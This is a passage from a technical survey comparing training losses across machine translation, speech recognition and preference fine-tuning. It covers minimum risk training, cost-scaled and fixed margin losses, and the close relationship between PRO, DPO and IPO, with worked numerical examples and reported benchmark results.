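Wang and Sennrich propose exposure bias as the explanation, since it may lead a model to rely too much on the words already written and too little on the input. To test this, they compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of random sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar domains, the likelihood-trained model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only at the first few tokens. After that, it gave both about the same probability, so it did not further penalize a translation that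 started badly. MRT widened the gap at later positions. The pattern fits the explanation well, but MRT changes both the objective and the text that the model trains on, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### The same formula in SLiC

SLiC includes the MRT formula among its possible losses. Zhao and colleagues call it the expected reward loss:

L = −Σ s(y) · P(y | x) / Σ P(y′ | x)

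Here s(y) is the candidate's similarity to the human-written target. The training loss is exactly MRT with α = 1 and −s(y) as the per-candidate loss. Zhao and colleagues also call it "expected minimum risk" and cite Edunov and colleagues for it. Zhao and colleagues generated the candidates once, before training, whereas Shen and colleagues sampled them from the current model. Zhao and colleagues preferred a ranking loss because it scored slightly better in their comparison.

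### Group-based policy gradients

The term "cost minus mean cost" also appears, with the sign reversed, in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method for language models that *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) credits to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. GRPO samples a group of outputs for one input, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is minus the task cost, A, B and C get values of about +1.30, −0.16 and −1.14, so A again goes up and the others go down. MRT weights candidates by Q, whereas GRPO gives every sample equal weight, but this difference nearly vanishes at Shen and colleagues' α of 0.005, where Q is close to uniform. Dividing by the standard deviation is a larger change, because it makes the pushes equally strong whether the outputs differ a lot in quality or only slightly.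 Unlike MRT, GRPO also limits how much each update can gain by moving away from the model that produced the samples, and usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Speech recognition researchers have used both methods for the same purpose. Their version of MRT minimises the expected number of word errors over an n-best list. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes it with the same two steps, renormalising probabilities over the list and subtracting an average error from each candidate's error. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, Novosad (2026) shows that this loss is REINFORCE with minus the word error rate as the reward and the list's mean as the baseline.

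In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with the same reward. Their results resemble Wang and Sennrich's. Gains were mostly moderate on familiar datasets, but on meeting recordings unlike the training data, the word error rate of their smaller model fell from 56% to 20%, almost entirely because it stopped inserting words that nobody had said. They also removed the divergence penalty, making GRPO more like MRT, and saw no significant change in error rates.

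Both methods learn only from differences within the candidate set. Novosad applied the minimum-error loss to a speech model that already transcribed its training data almost perfectly. There, the best candidate was better than the model's usual output by only 0.007 percentage points, so the gradient was mostly noise, and all four training runs raised the word error rate by 6 to 9 points. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) deals with this by keeping only the training recordings with the largest gap between a typical sample and the best one, because a group with equal rewards contributes no gradient.

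MRT itself is still used occasionally. In *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation*, Phan, Abebe and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight language model to convert power outage reports into a standard XML format, with 1 minus BLEU as the loss. Average accuracy rose from 16% to 69%, mostly because the model learned the right XML tags. The 16% is for the model before any fine-tuning, so ordinary likelihood training on the same reports might have achieved much of the gain. Phan and colleagues note that few others have applied MRT directly to large language models.

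## How large should the gap between good and bad outputs be?

Margin losses, unlike minimum risk training, set a target for the gap between the scores of good and bad candidates. The simplest kind requires the better output to score higher by a fixed amount. The kind that translation researchers adopted from machine learning requires a larger gap when the other output is worse.

### A margin that grows with the cost

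In ordinary classification, all wrong answers are equally wrong. A wrong translation may contain one clumsy word or be complete nonsense, and it would be odd to demand the same gap in both cases. Edunov and colleagues trace the usual solution to Taskar and colleagues (2003) and Tsochantaridis and colleagues (2005), who worked on outputs with many interdependent parts. For every wrong output y, the score of the correct output y* has to satisfy

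s(y*) ≥ s(y) + cost(y)

The loss is the largest amount by which any output breaks this rule:

L = max over y of [cost(y) + s(y) − s(y*)]

The correct output costs nothing and contributes zero, so the loss is never negative.

Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015) point out in *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction* that this loss, unlike the one used in likelihood training, can't be small while the system's output is bad. If the system outputs ŷ because it has the highest score, then s(ŷ) − s(y*) is at least zero. The term for ŷ is therefore at least cost(ŷ), and the loss is at least as large as that term.

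However, the loss can be large even when the output is nearly fine. Suppose A is the correct output in the running example. B's cost is only 0.3 higher than A's, but its total log probability is 4 higher, so the loss is 4.3. Training could reduce the log-probability difference to 0.1 and the loss to 0.4, but the system would still output B.

### Hope and fear in translation tuning

MERT could tune only a few weights reliably. In *Online Large-Margin Training of Syntactic and Structural Translation Features* (2008), Chiang, Marton and Resnik proposed replacing it with a margin method called MIRA (the margin-infused relaxed algorithm), building on 2007 work by Watanabe and colleagues. MIRA goes through the tuning sentences repeatedly. At each sentence, it makes the smallest change to the weights that gives a good candidate the required lead over a bad one.

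The "smallest change" requirement is essential in a linear model because a margin is meaningful only if training also limits the weights. Doubling every weight doubles every gap between scores without changing the ranking, so a system that already ranks its candidates correctly could otherwise meet any margin by scaling up its weights.

Because the system may need extreme weights to produce the human translation, if it can produce it at all, MIRA takes both candidates from the system's own output:

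hope = the candidate with the highest score − cost

fear = the candidate with the highest score + cost

The hope candidate is good and already within the system's reach. The fear candidate is bad, but the system likes it, which makes it the most urgent one to push down. If Δh is the difference between their feature values (hope minus fear), the update is

w ← w + step · Δh, where step = min(cap, shortfall / ‖Δh‖²)

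The shortfall is the required lead minus the actual lead, and ‖Δh‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δh. The cap stops one odd sentence from moving the weights too far.

In the log-linear example from the MERT section, A scores 2, B scores 3 and C scores −2. With the original costs, B is both the hope and the fear candidate, because its lead of 1 in score outweighs cost differences of a few tenths. MIRA would then change nothing, so the costs need to be on a scale similar to that of the scores. Multiplying them by 10 makes A the hope (2 − 2 = 0) and B the fear (3 + 5 = 8). A should lead B by 3, the difference between their costs, but trails by 1, so the shortfall is 4.

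If only the length weight can change, Δh is 1 and the full step is 4. This gives A exactly the required lead over B, with scores of 2 and −1, but it also raises C, the worst candidate, to 6. With a cap of 0.5, the weight would move in smaller steps and MIRA would choose a new hope and fear on each visit, so C would become the fear candidate before it had the highest score.

Chiang and colleagues used MIRA to tune 56 weights at once and gained 2.6 BLEU points on part of an Arabic–English test set. Within a year, MIRA was used to tune a system with more than 10,000 added features, for a gain of 1.5 points. Much of these gains came from the new features, which MERT could not have tuned, so the gains are weak evidence about the effect of margins.

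### Three margin losses for neural networks

Wiseman and Rush brought margins to neural translation in 2016 with *beam search optimisation*. Their method runs beam search during training and checks partial translations, because a margin between complete outputs doesn't help if the search drops the good one partway through. After each token, the beginning of the human translation must outscore the lowest-ranked candidate in the beam by a margin. If it doesn't, training raises its score and lowers the candidate's. If the human translation has dropped out of the beam, the search restarts from its beginning up to that token.

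Checking every partial translation raised BLEU from 24.03 to 26.36 on a small German–English task. Edunov and colleagues rebuilt the same starting model, and minimum risk training, which uses a loss on complete outputs, raised their version's score from 23.93 to 26.68. Checking partial translations therefore had no clear advantage over a loss on complete outputs.

Edunov and colleagues also adapted three older margin losses. They replaced the human translation with a pseudo-reference, the candidate with the best sentence-level BLEU, which did slightly better in early tests. If y* is now this candidate and Δ(y) is cost(y) − cost(y*), the losses are

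max-margin = max(0, β·Δ(ŷ) − s(y*) + s(ŷ))

multi-margin = Σ max(0, β·Δ(y) − s(y*) + s(y))

softmax-margin = −s(y*) + log Σ exp(s(y) + cost(y))

The sums run over the candidate set. Max-margin tests only one competitor, ŷ, the candidate with the highest model score. Multi-margin applies the same test to every candidate. The number β scales the margin to suit the scores, much as the factor of 10 did for MIRA. Edunov and colleagues tuned β on held-out data. For the two hinge losses, they used per-token averages of the network's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, as scores. The example below uses per-token log probabilities instead, with β = 1.

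| Competitor | Lead A needs | Lead A has | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

C has the highest score, so the max-margin loss is 0.7. The multi-margin loss is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. B adds 0.1 because A outscores it by only 0.2, which is less than their difference in cost. Max-margin pushes A's score up and C's score down equally hard. Multi-margin also pushes B's score down, as hard as C's, because the gradient of a hinge doesn't depend on the size of the shortfall.

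The competitor in the max-margin loss has to be a candidate other than y*. Otherwise the loss would drop to zero as soon as y* scored highest, however narrowly, and the margin would have no effect.

Softmax-margin works like likelihood training on the candidate set, except that it adds each candidate's cost to its score, which makes bad candidates count as more probable than the model rates them. In the example, the loss is 1.62, compared with 1.11 without the costs. The costs raise C's share of the probability from 40% to 49%, while B's stays at 27%, so C receives more of the downward push. Unlike the two hinge losses, softmax-margin never reaches zero.

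A margin sets only a minimum gap. Bahdanau and colleagues instead trained a speech recogniser's score to equal the task loss, so lower scores are better. Each output then has its own target, independent of the other outputs' scores, and a gap can be too large as well as too small. This reduced the character error rate by 13% compared with likelihood training when neither system used an additional language model.

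### Fixed and scaled margins in SLiC

SLiC uses the same hinges on total log probabilities. Zhao and colleagues define three versions. In the first two, y₊ is the better and y₋ the worse candidate of a randomly drawn pair, and q is the candidate's similarity to the human-written target:

rank = max(0, β − log P(y₊) + log P(y₋))

margin = max(0, β·(q(y₊) − q(y₋)) − log P(y₊) + log P(y₋))

list-wise = Σ max(0, β·(j − i) − log P(yᵢ) + log P(yⱼ))

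The rank loss requires the same lead for every pair. The margin loss scales the lead by the difference in quality, as structured max-margin does. The list-wise loss sorts all the candidates from best to worst and sums over every pair, requiring the better candidate to lead by β times the difference in their ranks. Zhao and colleagues took the list-wise loss from BRIO, a summarisation method that Liu and colleagues published earlier in 2022.

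With β = 1 and differences in cost used in place of differences in similarity, the loss for A against B is 1 + 4 = 5 under the rank loss and 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 under the margin loss. The list-wise loss is also 5, because A and B both score above C by more than the required margin.

B's lead of 4 accounts for most of the loss in each case, so the choice of margin hardly matters yet. It matters near the end of training, when A has overtaken B and the loss determines how far apart the two scores must be. The rank loss stops separating them when A is 2.7 times as probable as B, and the margin loss stops at 1.35 times.

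The same β would have a very different effect on per-token scores. For two outputs of ten tokens each, a per-token lead of 1 makes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as probable as the other. So margins from different methods are comparable only if the methods use the same kind of score.

A fixed margin did slightly better in Zhao and colleagues' tests, even though it requires as much separation between two nearly equal summaries as between a good one and a bad one. They conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact differences in similarity.

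### From task costs to annotators' ratings

The cost-scaled margin reappeared in 2023 in the reward model of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual loss for a pair is −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ and r₋ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected output and σ is the logistic function. Llama 2's developers had asked annotators how much better the preferred output was, and they subtracted a margin m that depends on the answer:

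L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋ − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of margins researchers tried was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the preferred output leads by 1, raising the margin from 0 to 3 increases the loss from 0.31 to 2.13 and the push to widen the gap from 0.27 to 0.88 (the maximum push is 1).

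Llama 2's developers compared reward models trained with and without the margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin could make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose outputs were easy to tell apart. One would expect this, because those pairs have the largest margins.

The loss resembles structured max-margin, except that the margin depends on a rating instead of a difference in cost, and it has a different effect inside a logistic function. The table compares the two losses when the better output's lead over the worse one is smaller or larger than the margin.

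| Lead minus margin | Hinge loss | Hinge push | Logistic loss | Logistic push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 4 | 1 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The hinge and logistic losses are almost identical when the gap is far below the margin, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives the logistic form as a smooth approximation of the hinge. The hinge loss ignores a pair once it meets the margin, so its margin sets a target for the gap. The logistic loss still pushes the gap wider at that point, with half its maximum strength, and the push never falls to zero. Its margin therefore controls how long a pair keeps a strong influence on training, and the final gap also depends on when training stops.

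Afsharrad and colleagues prove a related result for their own logistic-type losses. If the model already places every training pair correctly, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so no finite solution is best. Inflating the weights of a linear translation system had the same effect. Afsharrad and colleagues use a similar remedy, adding a penalty on large boundaries.

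They also object that nobody derived the margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from a model of how people give ratings. They instead divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each rating, and learn the boundaries from the data together with the reward model, so as to make the recorded ratings as probable as possible. The gap for a pair rated "slightly better" can then be too large as well as too small.

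Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on two datasets with seven levels of preference, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. The "weighted" column is for a loss that multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by the strength of the preference instead of using a margin.

| Base model | Training data | Llama 2-style margin | Weighted | Learned boundaries |
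| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 84.3 |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 76.4 |

Learned boundaries matched or beat the hand-set margin in all six cases. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, they beat it in four of six cases. The simple weighted loss also beat the margin in five of the six cases above, so a margin isn't obviously the best way to use the ratings.

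The learned boundaries had a clearer advantage in predicting the ratings themselves. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, predictions made with them were within one level of the annotators' rating 72.5% of the time. The figure was 48.7% for a model trained with the hand-set margin, even after the researchers fitted boundaries to its rewards once training was complete.

### When the judge gives only a choice

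Most preference data record which output people chose but not how much better it was. Every preferred output then has a task cost of 0 and every rejected output a task cost of 1. The difference is 1 for every pair, so the scaled margin becomes a fixed one.

Fixed margins are accordingly common in preference fine-tuning. SLiC-HF, the 2023 version of SLiC that learns from human feedback, uses a hinge with one margin for all pairs. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a logistic loss with a constant γ:

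L = −log σ(β·ā₊ − β·ā₋ − γ)

ā₊ and ā₋ are the log probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected output (a later section covers the effect on length), and β now scales the scores instead of setting a margin. Suppose β is 2 and the margin γ is 1. The per-token scores already put A and B in the right order, and the margin raises the push on that pair from 0.40 to 0.65. The scores put A and C in the wrong order, and the push on that pair rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The margin therefore has the largest relative effect on pairs that the model already gets right, and training on them continues for longer.

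### Margins for individual pairs

Several methods try to recover how much better the preferred output is, which a simple choice between two outputs doesn't record. The closest to the translation losses is ODPO (DPO with an offset), which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2024. DPO measures how much the preferred output's lead has grown, and ODPO subtracts an offset from that growth. The offset is based on a reward model's scores for the two outputs, which serve the same purpose as BLEU in structured max-margin. The drawback is that errors in the reward model's scores lead to errors in the margins.

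Sun and colleagues set each pair's margin using the model they are training. Their method, γ-PO, gives a larger margin to pairs where the model already favours the good output by a large gap, and a smaller margin to pairs where the gap is small or negative. They reason that a small gap often indicates an ambiguous or mislabelled pair, which should have less influence on training. This is the opposite of the hinge loss, which ignores a pair once its gap is large enough.

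They added these margins to SimPO and tested four models. Each model wrote five answers per prompt, and the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair. Each score below is the average of three win rates from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On both benchmarks, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor.

| Model | SimPO, constant margin | SimPO, margin per pair |
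| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.2 | 46.0 |

Some of the individual differences are within the benchmarks' margins of error, but all four averages improve by at least two points. The reason for the gain is less certain. If the method worked mainly by discounting mislabelled pairs, its lead should grow as the labels get worse. But when Sun and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels for Mistral, the lead went from 2.1 points with the original labels to 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20%. They didn't compare γ-PO with ODPO, although they could have calculated ODPO's offsets using the reward model that they used to pick their pairs.

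Chittepu and colleagues compared several sources of margin. They trained a Llama model with three billion weights using DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models have scored every answer. Their method, DPO-PoP, needs no scores. Instead, an annotator judges which of two preferences is stronger, say A over B or C over D. The model's current gap on the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger pair, because the stronger preference should have at least as large a gap. To keep training stable, they limit the margin to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

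| Margin in DPO | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 11.7% |
| 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Difference in dataset scores | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| None, but loss weighted by that difference | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| From comparisons of preferences | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The scores in the first column come from a reward model trained on the same dataset, so AlpacaEval 2, adjusted here for answer length, is the more independent test. On AlpacaEval 2, the constant margin did no better than no margin, and only the last method led by more than the uncertainty of about one point.

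These comparisons came from the dataset's scores, which a real annotator would not have. Chittepu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 5,000 preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini pick the stronger of two. DPO-PoP beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time, and DPO with margins from the dataset's scores beat it 56.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, the two methods scored similarly (11.1% and 10.4%), and both beat plain DPO (7.7%).

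How the preferences were paired also affected the results. The results above come from random pairs, in which strong preferences appear more often as the stronger member. When Chittepu and colleagues instead gave every preference equal representation, the model's accuracy in telling preferred from rejected outputs rose from 71% to 80%, but it won only 57.8% of comparisons with plain DPO. It had become better at the weak preferences and worse at the strong ones. A loss that enforces a gap on every pair can evidently train the model on distinctions that hardly affect the quality of its outputs.

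The weighted loss did better than a margin in most of Afsharrad and colleagues' tests but clearly worse in Chittepu and colleagues'. Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well a reward model ranks existing answers, while Chittepu and colleagues tested the answers a model writes after DPO. The equal-representation result suggests that a loss that works well for ranking may not work well for DPO, but neither group ran both losses on both tasks with the same data.

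## How close are DPO and IPO to the pairwise ranking used in translation?

PRO, which Hopkins and May introduced in *Tuning as Ranking* (2011), is very close to DPO. Given the same pairs and a suitable β, one round of either method on a log-linear model produces the same ranking of candidates. IPO's squared loss also has forerunners in translation, but they resemble it less closely than PRO resembles DPO.

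### PRO step by step

PRO keeps MERT's outer loop and replaces the line search with a classifier. One round goes as follows:

1. Translate the tuning sentences with the current weights, keep the 1,500 best candidates for each, and merge them with the lists from earlier rounds.
2. For each sentence, draw 5,000 pairs of candidates at random and discard those whose BLEU+1 scores differ by less than 0.05.
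3. Of the remaining pairs, keep the 50 with the largest difference.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the worse candidate's features from the better one's and label the result positive. Add a copy with all the signs reversed and label it negative.
5. Train a linear classifier to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. Its weights, w′, can serve directly as translation weights.
6. Set the new weights to 0.1w′ plus 0.9 times the old weights, and return to step 1, for up to 30 rounds.

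A classifier can do this job because the model scores the better candidate higher exactly when w·Δh is positive, where Δh is the feature difference from step 4. Using every pair would produce billions of examples, so Hopkins and May sampled pairs. They favoured pairs with large differences in quality because they cared more about ranking good translations above bad ones than about fine distinctions.

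The log-linear example from the MERT section shows how PRO's goal differs from MERT's. MERT accepts any length weight g between 1 and 2, because A then ranks first. PRO also requires B to rank above C, so g must be below 5/3, where the lines for B and C cross. Hopkins and May argued that weights that order the whole list correctly should generalise better than weights that only get the top candidate right.

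### Results against MERT and MIRA

Hopkins and May first tested whether MERT and PRO could recover a known set of weights. They invented 500 "sentences" with 100 candidates each, gave every candidate random features, and used the weights to compute its quality. MERT rapidly lost the ability to recover the weights as the number of features grew. PRO recovered them almost perfectly with anything from 10 to 1,000 features. Heavy noise in the features made PRO worse, but it still did far better than MERT.

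They then tuned two types of real translation system for three language pairs. The small feature sets had 15 or 19 features. The table gives BLEU on test data.

| System | MERT, small set | MIRA, small set | PRO, small set | Features in large set | MIRA, large set | PRO, large set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urdu–English, phrase-based | 17.7 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 2,250 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
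| Arabic–English, phrase-based | 41.2 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 6,333 | 41.7 | 41.9 |
| Chinese–English, phrase-based | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 1,828 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| Urdu–English, syntax-based | 21.4 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 277 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Arabic–English, syntax-based | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 352 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Chinese–English, syntax-based | 22.7 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 517 | 23.3 | 23.5 |

With few features, MERT, MIRA and PRO performed about equally. With many, MERT scored near zero in every round, while PRO matched or slightly beat MIRA. PRO's small leads mean little, because Hopkins and May ran a simplified version of MIRA that had scored 0.1 to 0.3 BLEU points lower than the full version in other tests.

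PRO's practical advantages are clearer. It optimised the weights two to three times faster than MERT's line search, and over five repeated runs its test score had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for MERT. It was also easy to add to an existing MERT system, and one of the paper's reviewers implemented it during the review period and replicated the results.

PRO's sampling step was a weakness. Dreyer and Dong (2015), in *APRO*, tried eight combinations of sampling settings with each of three mixing factors for step 6. The final BLEU score varied with the settings and collapsed to 7.9 in one case. Their method trains on all pairs, using a squared hinge loss and a sorting trick that avoids listing the pairs one by one. On six language pairs, it equalled PRO or beat it by at most 0.6 points, so PRO's particular sample of pairs was not essential. PRO could also produce output of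 the wrong length, which a later section covers.

### From a reward objective to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a different place. The usual way to train on preferences had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to people's choices, and then used reinforcement learning to find a language model P that maximises

average reward − β · KL(P ‖ P_ref)

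P_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from P, of log P(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution:

P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

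The best model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward r. With β = 0.5, if two outputs start out equally probable and one has a reward 1 higher, that output ends up about 7.4 times as probable as the other. Z(x), the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1, runs over every possible output, so nobody can compute it for a language model.

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving for the reward:

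r(x, y) = β · log [P*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and log Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains is the growth in the preferred output's lead since the start of training:

G = [log P(y₊) − log P(y₋)] − [log P_ref(y₊) − log P_ref(y₋)]

The predicted probability that people choose y₊ is σ(βG), where σ is the logistic function, and the loss is minus its logarithm:

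DPO loss = −log σ(βG)

With DPO, developers no longer need to train a separate reward model or sample from the language model during training. The gradient pushes log P(y₊) up and log P(y₋) down, each with strength β·σ(−βG), which shrinks as G grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate. Like every loss on a difference, the DPO loss can fall while both probabilities fall, as discussed in a section below.

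### The two updates in a log-linear model

PRO does not prescribe a particular loss, because the classifier determines it. Hopkins and May used a program called MegaM, whose documentation is a paper on optimising logistic regression. Bazrafshan and colleagues describe it as a binary maximum entropy classifier, which is another name for the same model. The loss in PRO's experiments was therefore logistic:

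PRO loss = −log σ(w·Δh)

The choice was partly for convenience. Hopkins and May got similar results with a support vector machine, which normally uses a hinge loss. With that loss, PRO would be a margin method like those in the previous section.

Now suppose that DPO trains a log-linear model instead of a neural network. The log probability of a candidate is w·h minus a normaliser that is the same for all candidates, so the difference between two log probabilities is simply w·Δh. If the reference model has weights w₀, then G = (w − w₀)·Δh and

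DPO loss = −log σ(β(w − w₀)·Δh)

This is logistic regression on the same feature differences, with β(w − w₀) in place of w. If training PRO's classifier on a set of pairs gives the weights w′, training with DPO on the same pairs gives w₀ + w′/β.

The classifier has no reference point, but step 6 of PRO supplies one. Write w₀ for the previous round's weights. The new weights are then

0.1w′ + 0.9w₀ = 0.9 · (w₀ + w′/9)

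The factor of 0.9 does not affect the ranking, so one round of PRO ranks candidates exactly as DPO does with β = 9 and the previous round's model as the reference. This assumes that any penalty on the size of w′ applies equally to β(w − w₀) in DPO. Hopkins and May added the mixing step for stability, because nothing else tied the classifier's weights to those of the previous round. In DPO, the divergence penalty ties the weights to w₀.

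PRO and DPO are still used differently. PRO generates new candidates and moves its reference point every round, whereas standard DPO keeps both fixed. PRO also takes its labels from BLEU+1, which gives each candidate a single score, so unlike human labels, they can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### What the reference model changes in a neural network

PRO's classifier refits all its weights in each round, which is impractical for a large network. Training has to continue from the existing model, whose scores already favour some outputs over others. The reference term then determines which pairs training focuses on first. The table uses the running example's total log probabilities (−10 for A, −6 for B, −16 for C), with β = 1. The "plain" loss is PRO's logistic loss applied directly to those scores.

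| Pair | Lead at the start | Plain loss | Plain push | DPO loss | DPO push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A over C | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The plain loss concentrates almost entirely on the pair that the model has in the wrong order. DPO starts with G = 0 for every pair, so it pushes just as hard to separate A from C as to correct the misordered pair, although A is already about 400 times as probable as C.

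DPO's loss can also become small before the order is right. If A moves from 4 below B to 1 below, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, even though B still scores higher. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that DPO learns to predict preferences from changes in probability, so a correct prediction means only that the ratio between the two outputs moved in the right direction. They cite earlier work which found that DPO often only modestly increases how frequently a model gives the preferred output the higher probability.

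This is partly desirable, because some of B's initial lead comes from having only 5 tokens rather than from its quality, and subtracting the reference scores removes that advantage. But the reference term clearly makes a substantive difference. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) sorts 33 training objectives by whether algebra can turn one into another. Ten of them, including DPO, are equivalent. RankNet, a pairwise ranking loss from 2005 that Hopkins and May cite as a precedent, is in a different class from DPO.

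### IPO's argument against DPO

The log-linear case also shows how DPO can fail. If some set of weights orders every training pair correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the logistic loss, so w′ has no finite optimum. As w′ grows, the starting weights w₀ become negligible in w₀ + w′/β, whatever the value of β.

PRO rarely ran into this with its small feature sets. The Urdu–English tuning set had 923 sentences, which gives up to about 46,000 pairs, and no choice of 15 weights is likely to order them all correctly. Dreyer and Dong also report that MegaM was set to penalize large weights. A neural network with billions of weights can fit every pair far more easily.

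In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made the argument for any model that can fit the data. If people always prefer A to B, Bradley–Terry can match that only with an infinite difference in reward. The best model under DPO's objective then gives B a probability of zero, however strong the divergence penalty is.

Real preferences are seldom unanimous, but small samples often look that way. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. With one annotator per pair, which is common, every pair looks unanimous. The older two-stage method is less vulnerable to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

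The argument is about where training would end if it ran indefinitely. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early limits the damage, but they wanted a loss whose optimum is itself close to the reference model.

### IPO's loss

IPO keeps the divergence penalty, with its strength now called τ, and replaces the reward with a win rate, the probability that people prefer an output to one drawn at random from the candidates. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so it cannot overwhelm the penalty. The exact solution has the same form as before, and the best value of G for two outputs is the difference between their win rates, divided by τ.

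To train on individual choices, IPO uses each recorded pair in both orders. With the preferred output first, the target for G is 1/τ. With the rejected output first, the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is, up to a constant,

IPO loss = (G − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.1, IPO's target is 5. In the running example, A starts 4 below B, so it has to end up 1 above B. If A's lead grew beyond 1, IPO training would reduce it, which DPO never does.

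The next table shows the value of G that minimises each loss for a single pair with many annotators, some of whom disagree.

| Share preferring A | Best G under DPO (β = 0.1) | Best G under IPO (τ = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

DPO's optimal gap more than triples when agreement rises from 80% to 99%, and becomes infinite at 100%. IPO's optimal gap is proportional to the majority's lead, so near-unanimous pairs don't dominate.

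IPO also avoids a restriction that DPO inherits from Bradley–Terry. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry implies that 88% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 80%, no set of rewards fits all three preferences, even though the majority preferences give a consistent order. Wills and colleagues prove that using a larger language model does not eliminate the resulting error. IPO's target is a difference between two win rates, and every output has a win rate whether or not the preferences fit Bradley–Terry.

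The original evidence for IPO is limited because Azar and colleagues tested it only on choices among three or four abstract options, with no text or language model. When the data ranked three options from best to worst, DPO converged to always choosing the best one, regardless of τ. IPO stayed close to its uniform starting point when τ was large. The experiments confirm the mathematics, but they cannot show how much this kind of overfitting matters in a language model trained for a few passes over its data.

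### Squared losses in translation and speech

Bazrafshan and colleagues had changed PRO in much the same way in 2012. They sampled pairs exactly as Hopkins and May did, but replaced the logistic classifier with linear regression:

loss = (w·Δh − difference in BLEU+1)²

A single matrix inversion solves this regression, so no iterative optimiser is needed. Over eight runs from random starting weights, the method averaged 26.4 BLEU on test data and PRO averaged 25.6. The lead is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, so it is at most weak evidence that regression is better. Regression reached its best tuning score after 14 rounds on average, and PRO after 20. Bazrafshan and colleagues think regression converges faster because it uses the size of each difference, which PRO discards once it has chosen its pairs.

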